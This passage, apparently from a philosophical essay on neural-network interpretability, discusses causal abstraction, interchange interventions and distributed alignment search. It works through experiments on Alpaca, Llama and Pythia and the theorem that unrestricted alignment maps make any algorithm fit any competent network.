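Geiger and colleagues argue for this from Woodward's view of explanation, on which explaining something causally means saying what would have happened if things had been different. For an algorithm to explain a network's answers this way, interventions on its variables have to correspond to interventions on the network. They call this principle "no computation without abstraction", echoing the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "no computation without representation". It holds that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after an invertible recoding. *Inducing Causal Structure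 for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier paper on training networks to have a chosen causal structure, rests on the same idea, that having a causal structure means satisfying a set of statements about what interventions would do.

The question of content arises when we explain someone's success by an algorithm. Suppose a three-year-old solves the puzzle, and we say that she does it by comparing the pairs and then comparing the results. This suggests that some state of her mind means "those two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues hold that the state can get this meaning from its causal role, which consists of what produces it and what it produces. They assume that the inputs already represent shapes and faces and that the output represents a yes or a no. B₂ then gets its content from its place between the inputs and the output, and whatever corresponds to B₂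 in the child or the network inherits that content.

They check the proposal against Harding's three earlier conditions for saying that a state represents something. The state has to carry information about the thing, the system has to use that information, and the state has to be able to misrepresent the thing. B₂ meets all three. Its value tracks whether the faces match, the answer depends on it, and setting it to 0 while both faces are smiling makes it misrepresent them and makes the answer wrong.

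Interchange interventions create errors of this kind on purpose. In the swap from (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0), the neurons h₁ and h₂ represented two matching inputs as different, and the network answered as if they were different. But the swaps don't determine what the network's inputs and outputs represent. The last two inputs could stand for smiles and frowns or for arrows pointing up and down, and every swap would have the same result.

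Although the principle gives only a necessary condition, Geiger and colleagues are "inclined to accept" that abstraction under a recoding is also sufficient for implementation. They reason that such abstraction already gives an experimenter the control that a causal explanation should provide.

They offer a difficult case of their own, a circuit with two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first two inputs match, but the circuit never uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step and passes it to the output. Keeping D₁ and replacing D₂ with a variable that records whether D₁ and D₂ agree gives an invertible recoding of the circuit. The recoded circuit is exactly the puzzle's algorithm, with D₁ as B₁ and the new variable as B₂. But to "set B₁ to 0", an experimenter would have to fix D₁ at 0 and also rebuild D₂ so that it is 1 exactly when the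 last two inputs differ.

It is hard to believe that this circuit solves the puzzle by comparing the two pairs separately. The experimenter who rebuilds D₂ seems to supply the structure rather than find it. Geiger and colleagues accept that many people will share this doubt, and suggest that it is about how the circuit would handle new inputs. But without some limit on the recoding, the sufficient condition seems too easy to meet, and later work on trivial matches has made this problem more pressing.

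### What the criterion says about one content

In the algorithm, the content "the first two inputs match" is one value of the variable B₁, and "the first two inputs differ" is the other. On the interventionist criterion, a network encodes this content separately if some part of its state, perhaps after recoding, can play the role of B₁. Copying that part from any source run must change the network's answer exactly as the corresponding change to B₁ would change the algorithm's answer. The experimenter must also be able to change that part without disturbing the part that plays the role of B₂, and changing both must give the same result in either order.

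At least for activations, this is a precise version of the functional discreteness that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought their networks lacked. It does not require B₁ and B₂ to have their own neurons, just as the hundreds and tens digits of 472 can be stored in a single variable.

The claim that a network encodes a content is always relative to an algorithm, a range of inputs and an alignment map. The algorithm needs at least two variables that the network could have mixed together. If it has only one intermediate variable, an experimenter can succeed every time by copying an entire hidden layer from the network's run on a source input. The network will then give its answer to the source input, because everything later in a simple layered network depends on that layer alone. This doesn't show whether the network keeps any two contents apart.

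This makes the criterion harder to apply to a store of facts than to the puzzle. Network A judged sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and an algorithm for it could have one variable for the animal and another for the property. Suppose a swap replaced dogs with fish but kept the fur, and the network then answered as it would to "Fish have fur". That would show that the network encodes the animal separately from the property while it processes a sentence, but not that it encodes "Dogs have fur" separately from "Cats have fur", because neither proposition is a variable in the algorithm.

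## How distributed alignment search finds a content spread over many neurons

Swapping whole neurons can separate two contents only if each content has its own neurons, which is rare in large models. One possible reason is that these models encode more contents than they have neurons, but Barez and colleagues warn that neurons with several unrelated meanings do not prove this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a simpler possibility. If the directions that carry the contents do not line up with individual neurons, single neurons will respond to several contents even when the network has enough neurons for each content to have its own. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) is a method for finding such directions.

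### Two contents on two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries two contents, a and b, each with the value 1 if it is true of the input and 0 if it is false. In the puzzle about pairs, a could be "the first pair matches" and b "the second pair matches". Suppose also that training has put a along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and b along (1, −1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives each direction a length of 1. The state of the layer is then

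h = a(1, 1)/√2 + b(1, −1)/√2

Later layers can recover a by adding the two activations and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2. Both neurons therefore contribute to both contents.

Take a base input with a = 0 and b = 1, and a source input with a = 1 and b = 0. The base gives the state (0.71, −0.71) and the source gives (0.71, 0.71). An experimenter who wants to change a alone has these options:

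| What the experimenter copies from the source | New state | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| the first neuron | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| the second neuron | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| both neurons | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| the part along (1, 1)/√2 | (1.41, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Copying the first neuron's activation from the source run to the base run has no effect, because it is the same in both. Copying the second neuron's activation changes both contents. To swap along the first direction, the experimenter measures how far each state lies along it, which is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, and moves the base state along that direction by the difference. This changes a but not b. The result is the state the layer would have on an input with both contents true, so the later layers process it as they would for that input.

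*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DAS, uses a similar example. Its network correctly reports whether two inputs are both 1. The first neuron is 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and the second is 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, which are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "yes" if the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose an experimenter guesses that the first neuron stores the first input, and copies that neuron from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The answer should become "yes", but the sum reaches only 1.54, so it stays "no". If the experimenter first rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁. Copying that coordinate and then undoing the rotation brings the sum to 1.88, and the answer changes as predicted. A failed swap of neurons is therefore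 weak evidence that a content has no encoding of its own.

### Learning which direction to swap

In both examples the right directions follow from the formulas. In a trained network nobody knows them in advance, so DAS learns them from examples:

1. The experimenter writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's answers and picks one of its variables.
2. They choose a place in the network, usually one layer and one token's position, and a number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy there.
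3. A program starts with k random directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. They form the columns of a matrix R.
4. The program runs the network on a base and a source, which gives two states, h_b and h_s. It replaces the base's state with h′ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b). Here Rᵀ measures the difference between the two states along each of the k directions, and R turns those measurements back into activations.
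5. The network finishes its run on the base from h′. The program compares the output with the answer that the algorithm gives when its variable takes the source's value, and adjusts R slightly to make that answer more probable.
6. After many such pairs, the experimenter freezes R and measures IIA on pairs that the program has not used.

With the two-neuron layer and k = 1, the program should learn the direction (1, 1)/√2 for a. The original version learns a full rotation of the layer instead of k separate directions, and assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable. If the algorithm has two variables, their subspaces are therefore at right angles, so overwriting one leaves the other's coordinates unchanged.

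The network's weights stay fixed, and the experimenter chooses the algorithm, the place and k, so the program learns only R. Nothing specifies what the variable's encoding should look like, so the program can settle on any directions that produce the predicted answers. Some critics therefore suspect that a learned direction can exaggerate a content's real effect. The restriction to rotations is also a choice. Geiger and colleagues note that any smooth, invertible recoding would work in principle, which leads to the objection that a less restricted search would find any content the experimenter looked for.

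DAS searches one place at a time, so an experimenter may have to repeat the procedure at many layers and positions to find the right one. *PLOT* (2026) points this out and proposes a faster way to narrow them down. Held-out pairs protect against an R that fits only its training pairs, but the best of many scores will still tend to be somewhat too high.

### The first results

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a network that had learned the hierarchical equality task from 1.92 million examples. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network classified pairs of new objects perfectly. They trained the rotation on 640,000 swaps and compared DAS with two ways of matching variables to whole neurons. In one, they tried many groups of adjacent neurons. In the other, they used the neurons closest to the directions DAS had learned. The table gives the best IIA for three algorithms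 that each solve the task perfectly. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50%.

| What the algorithm's variables record | DAS | Groups of adjacent neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether each of the two pairs matches | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| which object comes first | 55% | 54% | 48% |

The perfect score came from the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. In its second layer, the best score for the two-pair algorithm was only 57%. These scores are each the best of several attempts on the training swaps, but a 16-by-16 rotation has far too few parameters to memorise 640,000 swaps. The bottom row also shows that a rotation could not make this network follow every correct algorithm.

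The comparison with neurons is less conclusive. DAS did much better than any group of neurons tested, but nobody knows how well the best group would have done. The search through adjacent neurons reached 60%, while a different choice of neurons reached 73%, so the search had missed better groups. Testing every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would have taken an estimated 600 million seconds, or 19 years, whereas DAS needed 502 seconds.

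They also tested whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" held the relation or just a record of the objects. They trained a second rotation inside that subspace to find the identity of the first object, and it scored 51%, no better than chance. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation could isolate the identity of a single word inside that subspace with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace had appeared to encode the relation but actually recorded the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, so a perfect IIA doesn't guarantee that the content has been described correctly.

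### Prices in Alpaca

The original method requires a guess at k, and a layer with 4,096 dimensions allows 4,096 guesses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size of the subspace along with its direction. It lines up the rotated coordinates in a row and gives the variable the stretch between two movable boundaries, p and q. After a swap, the coordinate at position i is

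y′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) × (its value on the base) + mᵢ × (its value on the source)
mᵢ = S((i − p)/β) × S((q − i)/β)

where S is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Early in training β is large, so the boundaries are blurred and each coordinate is a mixture of base and source. Gradient descent can then shift the boundaries a little at a time. As β shrinks the boundaries sharpen, until each coordinate comes entirely from one run or the other.

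Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if a price fell between two given amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. One candidate algorithm checks the price against each limit separately. Suppose the base has limits of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $1.50, and the source has limits of $3.50 and $8.50 and a price of $9.50. Alpaca should answer "no" to both. But if the experimenter copies only the result of the lower check from the source into the base, the algorithm predicts "yes", because the base's price now counts as above the lower limit and is still below the upper one. Copying the whole state could not produce this answer, so the pair tests whether the two checks are separate.

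The algorithm with both checks reached an IIA of 86%, and one with a variable for only the lower check reached 90%. A rival algorithm that compares the price with the midpoint of the range reached 70%, and another that stores the range as a single item reached 72%. With random rotations, the first two algorithms score about 50% and the rivals about 60%, so the rivals improved on chance by only about 10 points. Successful subspaces used 5% to 10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

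All these figures are the best over seven layers, many token positions and three runs, so the tests with a frozen rotation are more convincing. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the lower check on one price range and tested it on another, where it scored 95%. For the algorithm with both checks, the score was 83% when they put irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, and 83% when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A direction that merely made the word "yes" more likely would have failed the last test. Boundless DAS also reached 69% on a model with random weights, which could not do the task, but that score fell to zero in the same tests.

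### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

DAS is now a standard tool. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues used it in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that such models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, so Llama might find the answer by moving six steps around the circle.

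Their algorithm has three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Suppose the base asks for one month after July and the source for three months after January. Copying only the starting month should give one month after January, which is February. Copying only the number should give October, and copying the result should give April. They trained DAS on 3,584 pairs for each task, using only questions that Llama answers correctly, and tested it on 512 others. At layer 18, with subspaces of at most 16 of the 4,096 dimensions, the best test scores were:

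| Task | Starting point | Number to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The first two columns are for the state just before the layer's MLP, and the last is for the state just after it. IIA for the starting month is about 80 points lower after the MLP, which suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs. In ordinary addition, DAS isolates the sum but only partly isolates the two numbers, so a network may separate contents more fully in one task than in a closely related one.

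*Whole-state patching* copies the entire activation at one position. At layer 15, copying the last token's state from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" makes Llama answer "Saturday", two days after Thursday. Swaps of this kind work 81% of the time because the number reaches that position before the weekday does. Once the weekday arrives, a whole-state patch there replaces both, so it can't change the weekday alone. DAS can change the weekday alone by patching only eight learned directions.

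Feucht and colleagues then tested the subspaces on a task they had not been trained for. They copied the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem. Llama tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, which suggests that the copied part stood for that sum and not for February, as it would if Llama were moving around a circle of months. Over 60% of these swaps produced the predicted sum, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. This worked even for questions that Llama had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, where 63% of the swaps produced the correct sum. Llama apparently adds ordinary numbers first and then converts the total to a month. The weekday results fit this explanation less well, because the swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5, which Feucht and colleagues assumed after seeing the results.

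The researchers also used the result subspaces to find 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the MLP's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. The same 28 neurons also do much of the computation for months, weekdays and hours.

### When the search fails or finds the same thing twice

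DAS sometimes fails, as any method must be able to do to be useful as a test. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in long additions, the 1 that passes from one column to the next. In the language model Olmo-3-7B, probes recovered the carry into a column with 74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But when Dalton tried to swap the carry using Boundless DAS, the model gave the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 held-out pairs, even though the learned subspace took up half the dimensions. At an earlier stage of the model's training, the figure was 1.6%.

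The carry may have no separate encoding in Olmo, or DAS may have missed it. Dalton had 1,024 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Alpaca, and counted a swap as successful only if every digit of the answer was right. A failed search does not rule out a content that the network encodes in a curved region of its activation space or in several places at once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also found the carry difficult in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. DAS's best IIA for the carry was 65% in Llama and 35% in the smaller Gemma. DAS was the best method overall in their comparison of ways to locate variables, but for the carry in Gemma, a learned selection of whole neurons did better than DAS's tilted directions, at 43%.

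Finding a subspace for each of several contents doesn't show that the contents are separate, because independent searches can find the same subspace. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. Models read a story in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer then appears as "she", and must choose a pronoun for the technician. They might use the technician's stated pronoun, the most recent pronoun, or the stereotype that technicians are men. Trinley and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace for each of these influences in each of six models. They then froze each rotation and tested it on examples designed to isolate the other influences. The rotation for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the other two, whose scores tended to rise and fall together. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the stated pronoun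 and the stereotype share one overlapping subspace, so the three searches found about two separable contents.

### Separate contents in shared neurons

The two-neuron layer is a counterexample to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument from shared weights, at least for contents that exist while the network is running. Every weight leading out of the layer's neurons can serve both *a* and *b*, and neither neuron is dedicated to one of them. Yet an experimenter can set *a* to either value without changing *b*, and the rest of the network responds as if only *a* had changed. Similarly, in Llama, the state of a single token contains both the starting month and the number to add, and an experimenter can replace either without changing the other.

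A direction is more than a way of describing the layer, because the choice of direction affects the result of an intervention. In the example, later layers add the two activations to obtain a, so they respond to the direction (1, 1)/√2 wherever the experimenter draws the axes. For Alpaca, replacing the learned rotation with a random one at one place reduced the score of the algorithm with both checks from 83% to 53%.

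This kind of separateness is limited because two activations can hold only two independent values. If the layer also carried a third content along a third direction, the values of a and b would fix the reading for the third, and no choice of directions would let an experimenter set all three freely. DAS tests a few variables at a time, on inputs chosen to vary them. When it succeeds, it shows that the tested contents are separable from one another, but the same swap may disturb many other contents in a crowded layer.

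## The objection that an unrestricted search finds any content in any network

Distributed alignment search searches only over rotations of a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible recoding of them. Critics object that this freedom lets an experimenter match a network to algorithms unrelated to how it works. Philosophers raised a similar objection decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

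### Rocks and walls that compute

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton, which is an abstract computer with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock also changes over four seconds, if only because its surroundings act on it, and Putnam argued that it is never in exactly the same state twice. Call its four states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If "A" means "r₁ or r₃" and "B" means "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any other sequence. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules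 has the right structure.

Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If a rock carries out every computation, this view can't explain why people have minds and rocks do not.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that the argument fails but shows that we need a better account of what it is to implement a computation. Putnam's labels describe only what the rock actually did, but an automaton's rules also determine what it would have done from another state or with another input. Chalmers therefore required the causal relations inside the object to match the rules. He also considered automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to some part of the object.

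In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program, the series of states the automaton actually goes through. As his title indicates, he did not think that facts about what would have happened should make the difference.

Like Chalmers's position, the interventionist criterion depends on what a system would do if its states were different. Every swap tests this for one of a network's states, and a rock with relabelled states would fail such a test. However, a recent theorem shows that Putnam's argument still applies to the criterion unless something limits the recoding.

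### Every algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Someone could put all the possible inputs in a numbered list, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and for digital images.
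2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some state from which the rest of the network would give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm, and each layer has at least one neuron to spare.
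5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The paper's abstract describes mapping any network to any algorithm, but the fifth assumption limits this to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem is about different ways of reaching those answers, and it covers the swaps that experimenters actually use, which copy values from runs on real inputs.

The proof builds the alignment map as a kind of lookup table. In a network that solves the puzzle about pairs, we can number the sixteen inputs by reading them as binary, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8. By the second assumption, a hidden layer has a different state for each input. The map recodes the layer so that each new coordinate alone identifies the input. If the layer has two neurons, input 13 becomes (13, 13) and input 8 becomes (8, 8). The first coordinate can now stand for B₁, the variable that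 records whether the first pair matches, because the input's number determines the value of B₁. The second coordinate is spare and records the base.

Copying B₁ from input 8 into input 13 gives the combination (8, 13). No ordinary run produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm predicts "alike" for this swap, so the builder picks any unused state from which the later layers output "alike". The builder does the same for the other 239 mixed combinations, matching the answer the algorithm predicts for each, so every swap succeeds.

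To keep the map invertible, each combination needs its own state. There are always enough states, because a tiny change to a state that clearly leads to "alike" gives another state that leads to "alike". By the first assumption, the swaps can be put in a numbered list, and no such list can use up all the available states. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. The proof strictly applies only to idealised networks, since real computers store activations with limited precision.

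The second assumption is needed. The small hand-built network from earlier violates it, because its neurons h₁ and h₂ are both zero whenever the first two inputs are equal. No recoding of the hidden layers can make this network follow an algorithm with a variable that stores the first input. Setting that variable to 1 makes the algorithm predict "not alike" for the base (0, 0, 0, 0) and "alike" for the base (1, 1, 0, 0). But both bases put the network's first layer in the same state, so the same swap must have the same result in both.

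A network that discards information can therefore rule out some algorithms, but large networks may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly maps different inputs to different states in every layer, again assuming unlimited precision. When they ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, no two produced the same state.

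If the theorem's assumptions hold, an experimenter learns nothing new about a network by finding a match. They already knew that the network performs the task and that its layers keep different inputs distinct, and it follows that the network matches every algorithm for the task. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A has four hidden units, so it probably meets the assumptions for any algorithm with up to three intermediate variables. One such algorithm first checks whether the sentence is "Dogs have fur", stores the result in its own variable, and handles all other sentences separately. A defender could then declare, without running any experiments, that Network A encodes "Dogs have fur" separately, and no sceptic should accept that claim.

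*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that an exact match under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented. The lookup table is an extreme case because every coordinate identifies the whole input, so "the first pair matches" can be read as easily from the spare coordinate as from the one that supposedly encodes it.

### A variable that exists only in the recoding

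Geiger and colleagues offer the circuit with D₁ and D₂ as a difficult case. It shows in more detail how a contrived recoding works. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ holds the final answer, and no variable records whether the second pair matches.

The recoding keeps D₁ as B₁ and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. This gives the right value on every input, because the final answer and whether the first pair matches together determine whether the second pair matches. The table shows what happens when an experimenter copies B₂ from the source (1, 0, 0, 0) into the base (1, 1, 0, 1).

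| | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not alike |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not alike |
| Base after the swap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | alike |

The algorithm predicts "alike", so the swap counts as a success. But D₂ was 0 in both the base and the source, and the swap changed it to 1. The experimenter used the recoding to calculate the answer that the algorithm predicts and wrote it into D₂, which the output copies, rather than moving any part of the source's state into the base.

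To hold B₂ at 0 on every input, the experimenter must rewire D₂ to ignore the second pair and output 1 exactly when the first two inputs differ. The algorithm gets the same result through its final comparison, a step the circuit lacks.

Geiger and colleagues concede that in such a circuit the vehicle of a content can't simply be a set of states. It would have to be an operation on the circuit. This is far from the usual idea of a vehicle, since the painted metal of a road sign is there whether or not anyone does anything to it. The theorem does not cover this circuit, because the circuit's two intermediate variables do not distinguish all sixteen inputs. A free choice of recoding can therefore produce a spurious match even where the theorem does not apply.

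### Learning a map for an untrained network

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a program might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether gradient descent could learn such maps from examples. They first trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on the puzzle about pairs, until the networks were right more than 99% of the time. Each object was a list of four numbers. They then compared three kinds of map:

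- The first kind leaves the activations as they are, and a search adds whole neurons to each variable's group one at a time.
- The second kind rotates the layer, as in ordinary DAS.
- The third kind is a *reversible residual network*, or RevNet, a small neural network built so that one can run it backwards exactly. It can bend and fold the activation space, and the experimenter can still convert the result back into ordinary activations.

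They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others. Whole neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, the IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer. The original DAS experiments had found a similar drop, which suggested that the separate comparisons are available early in the network but not later. With RevNets, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network keeps the comparisons.

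They also tried the maps on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex RevNets still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

A high score on a trained network might still be correct, since the network might be using the algorithm. To address this possibility, a further experiment trained networks to follow a known algorithm. The task has three pairs, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms always give the same answer on this task. One checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers "true" only if both checks succeed.

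Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first algorithm in its second layer, and another network to follow the rival. When they used rotations, the algorithm each network was trained to follow fitted perfectly, while the other had an IIA of about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. Rotations therefore identified the right algorithm both times. When they used RevNets, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network, and both scored 100% in the second. This is the clearest evidence that a flexible search can find an algorithm other than the one a network learned.

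### Who received the mango

The most striking results come from language models performing a task called *indirect object identification*. A text introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the person who received it. For example, the right continuation of "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other name.

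Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released with copies from many stages of training. The models ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the swaps covered half the dimensions at a middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task during training, but RevNets reached an IIA of 100% on all four sizes with random weights. RevNets also found a match in the fully trained versions of the two small models, which can't do the task, although the scores were lower than for the untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of small models become too similar to one another for the map to extract the necessary information.

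The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Rotations roughly followed the model's own progress, though they sometimes scored higher than its accuracy, and they came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say that this pattern inclines them to favour linear representations in this case, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument.

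A model with random weights has no algorithm for finding the recipient, so the ability must come from the map. The map is a RevNet, a neural network trained on a million swaps, and the states it receives still carry the whole text. It could learn the task from those states and then write in whatever state makes the later layers produce the right name. Its training on the smallest untrained model fits this explanation, because the error stayed level for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped, as often happens when a network learns a task.

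An IIA well above the model's own accuracy is a sign that the map is helping to produce the correct answers. When the base and the source have the same value for the variable, the swap should change nothing under the algorithm. But if the model's original answer to the base was wrong, a perfect IIA requires the swap to correct it.

These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption excludes networks that can't do the task. But they show less than the experiments on pairs, because the algorithm has only one variable, so the test can't show whether the model represents two contents separately.

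### Where the flexible search failed

The RevNets did not succeed with every algorithm. One algorithm for the puzzle about pairs stores the first object itself in a variable, and its IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. According to the theorem, a suitable map should exist, provided that the network gives different inputs different internal states.

Sutter and colleagues traced the failure to the RevNet's limited capacity. On the full set of 1.28 million swaps, it scored no higher than 55% even on its training examples. When they gave it only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those, apparently because it had enough capacity to memorise that many but not the full set.

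The network's states help explain why the large one was so hard. The researchers measured the smallest distance between inputs that agree on both comparisons and the smallest distance between inputs that do not. The second distance was about twice the first for the inputs themselves, and about 45 times the first in the network's third layer. The network had pushed together inputs that call for the same treatment, so only very small differences still identified the first object. The theorem holds however small those differences are, but a map that has to learn from examples does better with information carried by larger differences. Even a flexible search can therefore reflect something about how a trained network works.

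The second failure involved new names. In the main experiment, the training and test examples shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a match in the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. In their main text, they describe this as a general failure of the learned map, but their detailed results show it only for the untrained model. In the fully trained model, RevNets still scored 100% with new names, and rotations did reasonably well.

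One would expect this difference if the map for the untrained model had learned to handle particular names, while the map for the trained model relied on something the model itself does with any name. Testing on new names distinguished the two cases, which the ordinary score could not do. However, the test covered only one layer of one model, and RevNets' success on the trained model doesn't show that they found the algorithm it actually uses.

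### The theorem as a recipe for control

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and propose a more favourable reading. They compare it with results such as Conant and Ashby's, from 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results because they allow one to infer something about an agent's inner structure from its success. Similarly, for any algorithm that solves the task, one could use the proof to construct interventions that control the network just as one could control the algorithm. The interventions are modular, so one can set one variable and leave the others as they were. If explaining something means knowing how to manipulate it, Geiger and colleagues see nothing wrong with such a match between network and algorithm.

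The recipe does give the experimenter control, but only over the network's answer. In the example with sixteen inputs, the experimenter had to look up the algorithm's prediction for each of the 240 mixed combinations and know which states make the later layers give each answer. Someone who knows all this can already make the network answer "alike" or "not alike" at will, without mentioning B₁. The table only records which answers to produce, under the heading "B₁".

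The same problem arises under Woodward's ban on interventions that bypass the supposed cause. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, "setting B₂" means changing D₂, which is already the answer. A defender can reply that nothing has been bypassed, because after the recoding the answer depends on B₁ and B₂ exactly as in the algorithm. But this reply assumes that B₂ is a real variable of the circuit, which is the point in dispute.

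The comparison with Conant and Ashby doesn't help much either. Their result is informative because they conclude that successful regulators share a particular structure. Under Sutter and colleagues' theorem, however, a successful network matches every algorithm for its task, including algorithms that conflict with one another. The network trained to follow one algorithm for the three pairs counts equally as following the rival, so we can't tell from its success at the task which one it uses.

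The difficulty of finding the maps does not protect against spurious matches. Geiger and colleagues also find this difficulty reassuring, and say that even RevNets with several layers could not learn the maps, but this is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. RevNets learned maps for the comparisons of pairs and for the two rival algorithms, and they learned maps for the indirect object task in untrained models.

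Geiger and colleagues' reply is more persuasive if someone only wants to control one fixed network on a fixed set of inputs. It is hard to say what more that person could ask for. Geiger and colleagues admit that this situation is rare, because we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried. They conclude that a network can implement an algorithm that explains little about the network.

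This keeps the definition of implementation but makes it useless in the dispute about separate contents. If a network encodes a content whenever the recipe works, then nearly every competent network with enough neurons encodes nearly any content, and the sceptics are wrong by definition. To make the claim refutable by experiment, defenders have to limit the map or add a condition such as success on new inputs. Limiting the map has a drawback, though. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations miss some representations that more flexible maps can reach, while the more flexible maps are more likely to link features that have no causal connection.

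## The view that successful intervention needs further conditions

Interchange interventions can succeed under a contrived alignment map even when the network works quite differently from the algorithm. Some philosophers conclude that a successful intervention is only part of the evidence for a content. Further conditions are that the vehicle must be able to misrepresent, and that the match between network and algorithm must hold on inputs not used to find it.

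### Three conditions on a vehicle

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gave three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. She took the conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and presented them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

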